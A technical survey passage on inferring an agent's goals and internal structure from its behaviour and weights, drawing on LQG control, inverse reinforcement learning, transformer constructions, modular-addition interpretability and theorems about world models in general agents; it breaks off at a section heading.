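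### An optimal controller with a missing estimate

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the best controller does without part of the state estimate. The system is an oscillator with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = −x₂ + u + w₁

dx₂/dt = x₁ + w₂

y = x₁ − x₂ + v

The cost function penalises x₁ and effort, but not x₂. The Riccati equations produce a controller that estimates both variables, but its action depends only on the estimate of x₁. The two terms containing the estimate of x₂ cancel, so it doesn't affect the estimate of x₁ either. Deleting the estimate of x₂ therefore leaves the controller's actions unchanged and gives a network with one unit and the weights (−3, 1, −2).

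These are exactly the weights of the boat controller. The same three numbers are optimal for a boat on a line and for an oscillator, so they aren't enough to identify which kind of system the network is controlling. The network also has no complete model of the oscillator's current state, although it controls the oscillator as well as any controller could.

When Zheng and colleagues trained two-unit controllers on this problem, runs ended with different weights but the same optimal behaviour. No similarity transformation connects these controllers, because each has a redundant part that decays at a different rate. In *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2022) show that adding idle units with any stable dynamics to a controller does not change its behaviour or cost. They conjecture that for a randomly chosen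 LQG problem, the probability that an optimal controller has redundant states is zero, but this conjecture covers only controllers no larger than the system requires. A neural network usually has many more units than the problem needs, so it has room for idle ones.

### Controllers that keep no running estimate

Every network so far has carried an estimate of something from one moment to the next. A controller can instead store past readings and weight each by its age, as in the recipe for the boat. The weight on a reading of age t is −KLe⁻⁽ᴷ⁺ᴸ⁾ᵗ. When Q rises from 4 to 9, this weight changes from −2e⁻³ᵗ to −3e⁻⁴ᵗ, so a change of goal alters almost every weight. Sensor noise affects the same weights. When Q is 4, readings older than two time units account for only 0.25% of the total weight, so the controller can discard them with little loss.

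Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem*, train controllers of this type, which choose each action from the last p readings and actions. They treat this history as the state, which turns the task into one where the controller knows the state exactly. They prove that training converges to the lowest cost, to within an error that shrinks geometrically as p grows. *Policy Gradient Method for LQG Control via Input-Output-History Representation* (2025) takes a similar approach and notes that a controller can measure its input-output history directly, unlike the system's hidden state.

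A lookup table, such as the one for the maze agent, lists an action for each possible history, so it doesn't even need arithmetic. If a history is ten readings, each rounded to one of 100 values, the table needs 10²⁰ rows. Someone may have used a goal and a world model to fill it in, but the finished table contains neither as a separate part. Changing the goal would mean recalculating rows throughout the table.

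*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) starts from Scott Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The lookup table, an extreme case, shows that it logically does not. But the table is weak evidence about real networks, which are far too small to store one for any rich environment. It also does not show whether a limit on size, or the demands of competent behaviour, would rule out every design that behaves like an agent without agent-like architecture.

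Transformers, the networks behind most language models, give a less extreme example. They process a sequence of inputs with attention, which forms weighted averages over the sequence. In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) constructed a one-layer transformer that approximates a Kalman filter.

1. The transformer receives the last H pairs of an earlier estimate and the reading that came with it.
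2. For each pair, it calculates the new estimate that a Kalman filter would produce from that pair alone, giving H candidates.
3. It averages the candidates, giving more weight to those close to the candidate from the latest pair.
4. The average becomes the new estimate and joins the history for the next step.

A parameter β controls how sharply the weights fall off with distance. Goel and Bartlett prove that a large enough β keeps the transformer's estimate within any desired error of the Kalman filter's at all times. Once the latest pair is fixed, the order of the rest of the history does not matter, because the weights depend only on how close the candidates are. When H = 1, there is only one candidate, so the transformer is exactly a Kalman filter.

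This transformer feeds its own estimates back in, so it does not rebuild the estimate from raw readings. But it updates the estimate by a different procedure, using H candidates where a Kalman filter has one. When Goel and Bartlett use it for control, the feedback gain is used to calculate every candidate as well as in the final rule for acting. The part that looks like an estimator therefore depends on the goal, as the boat's recurrent weight does, and for the same reason. Goel and Bartlett prove that the controlled system still stays as close as desired to the path it would follow under the optimal LQG controller.

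A transformer can also run the filter in a much more readable way. The construction in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) stores the state estimate, its covariance and the intermediate results in separate memory slots, and carries out the filter's arithmetic on them step by step. The same architecture can therefore represent the solution in different ways. Both constructions show what a transformer can compute, but not what training would produce.

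### A planner that never stores its overall beliefs

The examples from control theory act by simple, fixed rules. An agent that searches for plans might seem to need more distinct parts. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) asked for a proof that systems which robustly steer distant parts of the world very probably contain a world model and a search process. He defined both as modules that interact with the rest of the system only through narrow channels. The search process receives a goal and returns a plan, and the world model receives observations and answers queries. He ruled out proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these modules.

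In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Alex Flint described a planner that mixes the two jobs. It starts with some plan and repeats three steps:

1. Sample N possible world models.
2. Score each one by how well it meets the modelling objective, for example by how well it fits the evidence.
3. For each model, adjust the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it if that model were true, with larger adjustments for models with higher scores.

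Suppose an agent has to choose a single displacement u for a boat, and the cost is 4(x + u)² + u², where x is the boat's unknown starting position. The evidence makes x = 3 four times as likely as x = 1. An agent with separate parts would first calculate the average position, 2.6, and then multiply it by −0.8 to get the best displacement, −2.08. Flint's planner would repeatedly sample the two positions. Each sample of x = 3 would move the plan towards −2.4, and each sample of x = 1 would move it towards −0.8, a quarter as strongly. If the steps gradually shrink, the plan settles at −2.08. The planner never calculates 2.6, and the one number it keeps depends on both the evidence and the cost.

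Flint argued that the planner should reach the same plan as an agent that first worked out a full probability distribution over world models. But the planner's memory would not contain a model representing its overall beliefs. Flint also thought it might be very hard to tell from the machine code which part was modelling and which was planning.

Another commenter, Q Home, doubted that the planner escapes separate modelling, since it must still find good models somehow. The objection has some force, because the planner still generates models and scores them by a standard that doesn't involve the goal. An analyst who watched it run could distinguish the scoring of models from the adjustment of the plan. But the planner has no lasting store of beliefs that a probe could read. Flint suspected that the two jobs could be entangled further, but didn't show how.

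The planner also needs more computation, as Flint acknowledged. If it takes 1,000 steps and samples 100 models at each, it scores models 100,000 times. An agent with a stored world model can evaluate the evidence once, use the result at every step, and reuse it when the goal changes. Flint said it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of the planner must separate modelling from planning, but nobody in the discussion proved this.

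Flint's own example gives the efficiency argument some support. A computer sends out simple robots every day and makes more copies of those that collected the most of some resource. The process improves over time, but it is hard to say where its world model or planning is. An engineer then speeds it up by training a predictor of how each robot policy will perform and searching for policies predicted to do well. The predictor is clearly a world model and the search is clearly a planner, and the engineer added both to save time. Even so, Flint suspected that this was only one of several ways to organise information for action.

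Merging can also be more efficient, as in the boat example. A controller that kept a, b, c, K and L separate would store five numbers and calculate a predicted reading at every moment, whereas the merged network stores three and does less arithmetic. Separation saves work when the goal changes often and the agent can reuse its world model. If the goal and the environment never change, combining their effects in advance takes less computation.

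### Trained networks that add on a circle

People built most of these designs deliberately. Research on modular addition shows how much networks trained on the same task differ internally. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by n, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The task involves no goal or world model, so this research bears only on whether networks with the same behaviour share an algorithm.

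Earlier researchers found that networks place each number on a circle at an angle proportional to the number, and repeat this at several frequencies. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers then combined the points for the two numbers being added in one of two ways. A "clock" network added their angles. A "pizza" network treated the points as arrows from the circle's center and added the arrows. The resulting arrow points halfway between the original two, and its length depends on how far apart they are. They found the clock in networks with learned attention and the pizza in networks with fixed, uniform attention.

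McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these circuits are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number within a range from its remainders under several smaller divisors. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The networks use a looser version that also works when n is prime. Neurons of one frequency respond to a set of possible answers that lie near each other on that frequency's circle, and the correct answer is the one that best fits the sets from all frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm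 of n, as their theory predicted.

In a later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues analysed all the neurons of one frequency together instead of one at a time, and the supposed difference in algorithm largely disappeared. They included a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed almost the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation.

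They did find a clear difference in another network, which received the two numbers' representations side by side instead of added together. Its first layer formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions. The torus keeps separate the two numbers that the disc has already combined. The networks give the same answers but hold different information at the same stage, so a probe for one of the original numbers could succeed on the torus and fail on the disc.

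The choice of measurement also affects which algorithm a network appears to use. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested how well mathematical descriptions of the clock and the pizza fitted artificial examples of each. Each description accounted for 81% of the variation in the other's example, so a good fit does not show which algorithm a network uses. The paper also applied Zhong and colleagues' measure of how much the network's score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza. Every network in the 2026 study scored at least 0.976, regardless of learning rule, so all of them fall on the clock side. This measure concerns the network's output, whereas the disc describes an earlier layer, so two networks can look alike in one and different in the other.

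## What behaviour can establish about a goal

Neither the weights of the three-weight network nor a complete record of its behaviour can determine which of its two gains, 1 or 2, is the feedback gain. Each answer implies a different goal.

### One boat controller, two goals

Engineers describe how a linear controller turns readings into actions with a transfer function, a ratio of polynomials in a variable s. If two controllers start from rest and have the same transfer function, they respond identically to any series of readings. The boat controller's transfer function is

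−KL / (s + K + L)

The gains K and L appear only through their sum and product, so swapping them does not change the transfer function. K = 2 with L = 1 and K = 1 with L = 2 both give −2/(s + 3).

Each pair of gains is optimal for a different problem. Throughout the table, the effort penalty has a weight of 1 and the sensor noise has an intensity of 1.

| Goal and world | K | L | Position weight Q | Random pushes W | Current a |
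|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong goal, weak pushes | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak goal, strong pushes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Stronger goal, weaker pushes, slight outward current | 2.5 | 0.8 | 4.75 | 0.16 | 0.3 |

The agent in the second row corrects an estimated error only half as hard as the agent in the first. But it expects strong pushes, so it gives each new reading twice as much weight, and the two differences cancel exactly. The third row shows that if the observer also has to guess what current the agent expects, a continuous range of goals and worlds fits the same behaviour.

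An observer who measured the real pushes and found W = 1 might conclude that the agent has the strong goal. That conclusion assumes that the agent's world model is accurate, because an agent that had the weak goal but overestimated the pushes would steer the same way.

Looking at the weights does not help either, because rescaling the unit turns one agent's weights into the other's. The network with weights (−3, 1, −2) can be interpreted as either a strong-goal controller whose activation equals its position estimate or a weak-goal controller whose activation is half its estimate.

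### Recovering both divisions from the weights

Suppose we have only the weights (−3, 1, −2), and assume that the activation is T times some estimate of the boat's position. The estimate is then the activation divided by T. Rewriting the network in terms of this estimate gives an output weight of −2T and an input weight of 1/T, so K = 2T and L = 1/T. The recurrent weight has to equal −K − L, which means

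−3 = −2T − 1/T, or 2T² − 3T + 1 = 0

The solutions are T = 1, which gives K = 2 and L = 1, and T = 1/2, which gives K = 1 and L = 2.

The same method works for larger systems, where T is a matrix. *Designing MPC controllers by reverse-engineering existing LTI controllers* (Hartley and Maciejowski, 2011) traces it to work by Bender and Fowell in 1985. *Exact observer-based structures for arbitrary compensators* (Alazard and Apkarian, 1999) developed that work further. The method applies to linear controllers that keep a linear system stable, however they were designed. If the equation for T has a suitable solution, the controller is equivalent to a state estimator followed by a feedback gain. If the controller has more internal states than the system does, the equivalent form also needs an extra component. The fact that a controller can be rewritten as an estimator and a feedback gain is therefore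 little evidence of how it came to be.

Each solution T divides the rates at which disturbances die away when the system and controller run together between the control rule and the estimator. For the boat, these rates are 1 and 2, and either one can go to the control rule, with the other going to the estimator. If the system and the controller each have n state variables, there are up to 2n rates to split equally, which allows as many as 6 divisions when n is 2 and 184,756 when n is 10. There are fewer when some disturbances oscillate as they die away, because the two rates that describe an oscillation have to stay together.

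The boat whose engine sets its acceleration has only two divisions. One has gains K = (2, 2) and L = (2, 1), which we derived from a cost weight of 4 on position and 0 on velocity. The other has gains K = (1, 2) and L = (2, 2) and produces exactly the same behaviour. Its gains are optimal for weights of 1 on position and 2 on velocity, if random pushes have intensity 0 on position and 4 on velocity. So the same behaviour fits both an agent that is indifferent to velocity and one that cares about velocity more than position.

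Engineers choose between divisions for practical reasons. Alazard (2011), in *Synthèse de correcteur*, recommends giving the fast rates to the estimator, and rewrites an aircraft's flight controller in this form to monitor the wind using its states. A division can therefore be useful even if nobody designed the controller around it. Hartley and Maciejowski wanted to convert existing controllers into model predictive controllers, which plan ahead and respect limits such as an engine's maximum thrust. The conversion requires an explicit estimate and an explicit cost. Every division reproduces the original behaviour until a limit takes effect. The choice of division then matters, and in their airliner example the fastest estimator was not the best.

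A similar test can distinguish two boat controllers if their wiring keeps the parts distinct. Suppose each controller receives the engine's actual output through a separate connection, and somebody switches off the engine and anchors the boat one unit from the wreck. Both estimates settle at 1. When the engine restarts, the strong-goal controller sets a velocity of −2 and the weak-goal controller sets a velocity of −1. The three-weight network has no such connection and would settle at −2/3 under either division, so the test cannot decide between the two divisions.

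### Finding a cost that fits

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every cost for which a given control law is optimal. He assumed a linear system whose state the controller can measure, a single action and a quadratic cost. For a boat with exact position readings and b = R = 1, the answer is

Q = K(K − 2a)

With no current, a gain of 2 implies Q = 4. If a current with a = 1 carries the boat away from the wreck, a gain of 1.5 implies Q = −0.75. This gain still brings the boat back to the wreck, but a negative Q would reward distance from it. No cost function of the ordinary form makes this gain optimal, so an optimal agent that behaves this way cannot have a goal of that form.

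The exclusion disappears if we allow more kinds of cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved that every fixed linear feedback rule is optimal for some quadratic cost that includes a product of state and action. For the gain of 1.5, one such cost is

(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x²

This cost is zero exactly when u = −1.5x, which is the rule the controller already follows. An agent with this goal aims only to follow that rule. We could write such a cost for any gain, so finding one gives no information about what the controller is for. Kreindler and Jameson extended the result to controllers with internal states by letting the cost also depend on how fast the action changes.

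An inferred goal is informative only if the observer has restricted the candidate goals in advance. "Stay near the wreck and save fuel" is a substantive claim because it would be false of many controllers.

### Beliefs traded for preferences

The boat's two divisions are an instance of a general trade-off between probabilities and utilities. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action a with the largest value of

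Σ p(s) u(a, s)

where p(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in that state. Only the products of p and u matter. If we double the probability of one state relative to the others and halve all the utilities in that state, every choice stays the same.

Suppose a maze agent knows that there is cheese in one of two corners, and it goes left. It may think the cheese is equally likely to be in either corner but value cheese on the left twice as much, or it may value all cheese equally but think the left corner is twice as likely to have it. In both cases, going left is worth twice as much to the agent as going right.

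Leonard Savage's classical theory of choice avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. An observer could also put cheese in both corners, in full view, and see whether the agent still prefers the left. This test would help only if the agent's taste for cheese on the left carried over to the new situation.

### Rewards that produce the same policy

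Inverse reinforcement learning extends Kalman's problem to agents that act step by step in any environment. The observer infers a reward function from the agent's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows what remains uncertain about the reward even when the observer has unlimited data and knows both the environment and how the agent turns a reward into a policy.

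An optimal policy reveals which actions are best but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational agent, for example, makes worse mistakes less often, so its error rates indicate how far the other actions fall short of the best. Even so, Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of change to the reward leave its policy unchanged.

Potential shaping is one way to change a reward function without changing what the agent does. It adds a reward for entering a state and a penalty for leaving it. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. We could add a reward of 9 for stepping onto the water square and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. At the moment of entry, the penalty is worth 0.9 × −10 = −9, so the two cancel. If the agent stays longer, a penalty of 1 for each extra step keeps the total at zero. The agent therefore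 behaves as before, although the new reward function seems to describe one that likes water.

The other change moves reward between the possible results of a single action. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step up leads to the cheese half the time and to an empty square otherwise. A reward of 10 for the cheese and 0 for the empty square has the same average as the reverse, so the agent steps up equally often under either. If someone then repairs the floor so that the step always leads to the cheese, the agent earns 10 for stepping up under the first reward and nothing under the second.

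Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the environment's dynamics have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly may assign any value to an action in the new environment. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to. If they depend only on the current state and action, the second kind of change is impossible. The first kind is still possible, but it doesn't affect which policy is best.

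### When competence is also unknown

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It defines a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so the planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. The observer has to infer the planner and the reward together.

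For every policy and every reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, because a planner may ignore its input and always return the same policy. The boat controller might be a competent agent that wants to be over the wreck, or it might just as easily be one that wants to be as far from the wreck as possible and always chooses the worst available action.

Although the second account seems contrived, Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject it by choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination. Given any program for a planner and a reward, a few more lines can run the planner to obtain the policy and then wrap that policy in a planner that ignores rewards. The result is close to the simplest combination possible. Another short addition reverses the signs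 of both planner and reward, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the original one.

They also argue, less formally, that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones. An account of a human would have to specify every bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. The results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen account was very short.

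Removing this ambiguity takes an assumption about competence rather than more observation, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. People often make assumptions about one another's competence, and for a trained network there is evidence to support one. If training lowered the boat controller's average distance from the wreck, we have reason to doubt that the controller is trying to get away and failing. But this evidence comes from the controller's history, not from its behaviour alone.

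### Goals written as beliefs

Some researchers doubt that goals and beliefs are different kinds of thing. In active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent has a model that predicts what it will observe. Its preferences are among these predictions, and it acts to make the predictions come true.

The boat's cost can be written in this form. The function exp(−(4x² + u²)/2) has the shape of a normal distribution in which x has a standard deviation of 1/2 and u has a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the cost low then amounts to keeping the boat where this distribution predicts, usually within half a unit of the wreck. A larger weight on position narrows the distribution of x, which makes the prediction more confident.

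This translation works for any quadratic cost of the ordinary form, so being able to make it is no evidence that a system stores its goal as a prediction. Goals and estimates are also used differently, even when they share a format. The controller should change its estimate of the boat's position when a reading contradicts it, but should move the boat when the estimate contradicts the prediction that the boat is over the wreck. A system that treated the two conflicts alike would either fail to act or wrongly estimate that the boat had already arrived.

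*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes a related idea, the goal-model, which has the same form as a world model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo contrasts this with a utility function, which scores every possible world, usually from simple features. For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of the ideal cathedral and keep working towards it without being able to say how much worse each alternative would be. The proposal also gives meaning to the distance between a belief and a goal. Ngo describes the idea as undeveloped, partly because it's unclear what a world model is.

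One commenter on the post compared goal-models to programs and preferences to the input-output tables that programs produce. Different goal-models could yield the same preferences, just as different programs can compute the same function. If so, even an observer who knew all of an agent's preferences could not tell from them which goal-model it had.

Another commenter discussed decision transformers. These networks learn from records of play. Given a desired result, such as winning, they predict which move a player who achieved that result would have made. They contain no reward function, but the commenter pointed out that they do not reliably choose the move most likely to lead to the result.

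For example, suppose half the recorded players made move A, of whom 60% won, and half made move B, of whom 20% won. Three quarters of the winners made move A, so the network chooses A three times in four. Suppose also that B always wins if the player follows it with the right move, which most players missed. The network would find that move once it had chosen B, because every winner who chose B made it. B is the better choice, but the network usually avoids it because it predicts its own future play from how weaker players played. An observer who assumed the network plans competently would misread this as a preference for A.

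### What varied environments add

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to predict what an agent will do in conditions like those already tested. The boat's two divisions predict the same action after every series of readings, so the observer can use either. Which goal the agent has matters when conditions change, and changing them on purpose can help identify it.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's goal. Representational ambiguity is only the choice of scale and zero point, as with utilities. Experimental ambiguity arises because the agent has not yet faced a choice that would separate two goals. If the cheese and the water are at the same end of a corridor, an agent that walks there could want either. The experimenter can then move the walls so that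 the cheese and the water lie in opposite directions, and the agent's next choice rules one out.

Each observed optimal policy places a set of linear inequalities on the reward, so every new environment can only narrow the range of candidates. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions can remove all experimental ambiguity with a small number of environments, which grows logarithmically. A reward that is equal in all states always remains a candidate, because it gives an agent no reason to prefer any action and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to identify a reward, with the aim of generalising to new ones.

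The method assumes that the agent understands each new environment and acts optimally in it. Consider a controller with exact readings that always sets the boat's velocity to −2x, whatever the current. An observer who applied Kalman's formula would infer Q = 4 with no current, Q = 2 when a = 0.5 and Q = 0 when a = 1. No single Q fits all three environments, so the observer can conclude that the controller isn't optimally pursuing one fixed objective of this form in all of them. Tests in still water alone could not have shown this. Arghal and colleagues think agents built on language models are unlikely to satisfy Amin and Singh's assumptions.

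### Measuring goal-directedness

A researcher can measure how well a proposed goal predicts behaviour, as MacDermott and colleagues did in 2024, rather than try to identify one true goal. In a maze with four possible moves, a random guess gives each move a probability of 1/4. If an observer who assumes that the agent wants the cheese can give its actual moves a probability of 0.9, that hypothesis predicts behaviour much better than chance. But the boat's strong goal with weak pushes and its weak goal with strong pushes predict the same actions, so a score based on prediction can't distinguish between them. According to Arghal and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures also have problems when goals are coarse or underspecified, and when several agents interact.

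An agent can perform poorly because it lacks ability rather than because it lacks goal-directedness. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of goal-directedness that accounts for an agent's abilities. If separate tests of an agent's skills suggest it could reach the cheese in 90% of mazes, but it does so in only 60%, the shortfall would count against its goal-directedness. The same 60% would not count against an agent whose skills allowed no better. They found that goal-directedness in language models was measurably distinct from performance and consistent across tasks.

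Arghal and colleagues' behavioural experiments show that such tests are useful but leave some ambiguity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to reach a goal square in grid mazes that it could see in full as text. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its accuracy. This is evidence against the model relying on a habit such as favouring one side of the grid.

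They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The model collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in an identical maze without the key.

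These results rule out the simple hypothesis that the model cares only about the goal square and plans perfectly, but they do not determine what should replace it. The model might give keys some value of their own, or it might act as if a door could still be in the way. It might also have a habit of approaching keys that involves neither a value nor a belief. The first explanation attributes the behaviour to a preference and the second to a belief, as in the boat example. An experimenter could try to distinguish these two by making it more obvious that there is no door, but results from the mazes already tested cannot distinguish them.

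### The limits of prediction in new environments

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour outside the tested range. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an observer knows what an agent is trying to maximise and has complete data on the results of its decisions in one environment. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally on a world model that correctly predicts those results.

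In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In the observed population, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure status. Among these patients, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. The AI may then have to treat people who all have this status because they take a second drug. One would naturally expect it to choose treatment 1.

But patients who naturally have the status may differ from those who acquire it through a drug. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything observed. In one, treatment 1 would succeed in 80% of the new cases and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second treatment 0,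 though both have the same goal and have behaved identically so far.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in this kind of new environment. When the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative would be better even if all the unknown cases turned out badly for the alternative and well for the decision. In the medical example, treatment 1 could succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of cases, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

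If the status had occurred naturally in 90% of the original patients, and the success rates among them had been the same, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 90% of cases and treatment 0 in at most 55%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0, whatever its internal structure, as long as its behaviour satisfied the assumptions. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

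## What good performance implies about internal structure

An agent's behaviour can reveal something about its internal structure, even when it leaves the agent's goal ambiguous, if only certain structures could perform so well. A system that reliably steers its surroundings seems to need information about how they work and some way to rank the possible outcomes. Several theorems support the claim that it needs this information, but they give much less support to the idea that its goal is represented in a separate part of the system.

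### The agent structure problem

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a page on a research wiki, describes the idea as a pre-formal conjecture. Another page on the wiki, *Behavior versus structure*, explains that the answer matters because structure determines what a system will do on untested inputs, and behaviour on a limited set of inputs may not reveal that structure.

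One objection to Garrabrant's conjecture is that a lookup table could behave like an agent. Garrabrant replied that producing such a table might require searching for it with an agent-like architecture. His fuller version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

This reply offers little help to a researcher looking for a goal inside a network. The Sphex wasp repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and one commenter suggested that the search for a good routine took place in the wasp's ancestors. Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution. By that standard, training could be the agent-like process and the finished network could resemble the wasp.

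John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, wanted a theorem about the system itself. An example from the discussion of his post shows why he limited it to systems that steer the world robustly. A script that exploits an unknown flaw in Linux could take over many computers without a world model or planning, but it would stop working once somebody fixed the flaw. Wentworth also required the theorem to cover environments with hidden state, because agents in the real world never see everything.

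*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, by Alex Altair, divides agent structure into a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. Success at an easy task does not show that a program has this structure. For example, a program that always follows the left-hand wall will get through any maze without loops. Altair therefore considers performance across a varied class of environments, and excludes lookup tables by limiting the length of the program. He hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum degree of agent structure for a program of a given length, running time and performance. Altair acknowledged that this was not yet even a conjecture, because "degree of agent structure" and most of the other terms had no definition.

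### The good regulator theorem

A theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970 seems to have settled part of the question. Their paper's title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The best regulator, in their sense, makes an outcome as predictable as possible. They prove that such a regulator, if it contains no unnecessary randomness, always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. They call it a model because its response is a function of the system's state.

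Wentworth criticised this in an earlier post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The proof assumes that the regulator observes the state perfectly, so a regulator that just copied its input could count as a model. The theorem extends to regulators that must infer the state from other data, but it shows only that such a regulator is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the state and then acts on it. The boat controller that weights past readings by e⁻³ᵗ is likewise equivalent to one with a position estimate, but it never calculates the estimate.

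### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A regulator that always took the same action could satisfy Conant and Ashby's definition, so Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *General agents contain world models*. They ask whether an agent's choices contain enough information to predict the effects of actions. Their world model is a list of transition probabilities, each giving the chance that a certain action in one state leads to another state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state exactly, and that it can get from any state to any other.

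The agent receives a goal and returns actions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a set of alternative sequences, any of which counts as success. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ on goals up to depth n if its chance of success on every such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

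Suppose the floor of the maze is slippery and a researcher wants to know how often a step up from one square succeeds. The researcher can infer this from the agent's choices without ever watching it step from that square.

1. The researcher gives the agent an either-or goal. It has to try the step 10 times, and its first action commits it to one of two results: at most r successes, or more than r.
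2. The researcher repeats the question for each r from 0 to 10.
3. When r is small, "more than r" is the better choice. As r rises, the agent eventually switches to "at most r".
4. The switch happens near the median number of successes, so dividing that value of r by 10 gives an estimate of P.

If P is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35% and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. The best choice therefore changes at r = 7. A researcher who saw an optimal agent switch there could conclude that P was between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more attempts would narrow the range.

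An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two alternatives have similar chances. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.11. Raising the depth to 501 lowers it to about 0.03. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, would need a depth of 4,501 for the same accuracy. Competence at long sequences can therefore reveal a good deal about the environment even when the agent usually fails.

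Richens and colleagues also tested an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Training it on longer records of random exploration made it competent at deeper goals. At every depth it failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. The error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%.

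The result depends on long sequences. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent whose goals all concern the very next step need not have learned a world model, because its policy gives no useful bounds on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It chooses the action more likely to lead to the cheese, whether the chances for two actions are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

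Later work finds similar information in networks trained on far fewer goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts world models from networks that estimate the long-run value of each action. One network learned to move the fingertip of a simulated arm to target positions after training on only four goals. The model extracted from it was accurate enough to train new, near-optimal policies on three tasks. Networks that performed better tended to yield more accurate models.

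Narrower competence implies less about an agent's internal structure. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent competent at a limited set of tasks encodes a partial world model, covering the actions relevant to those tasks. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent falls short of the required competence in the real environment, an observer can construct a different environment in which the same policy would meet the standard, so the policy alone doesn't identify the individual transition probabilities.

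### What it means for a policy to contain a model

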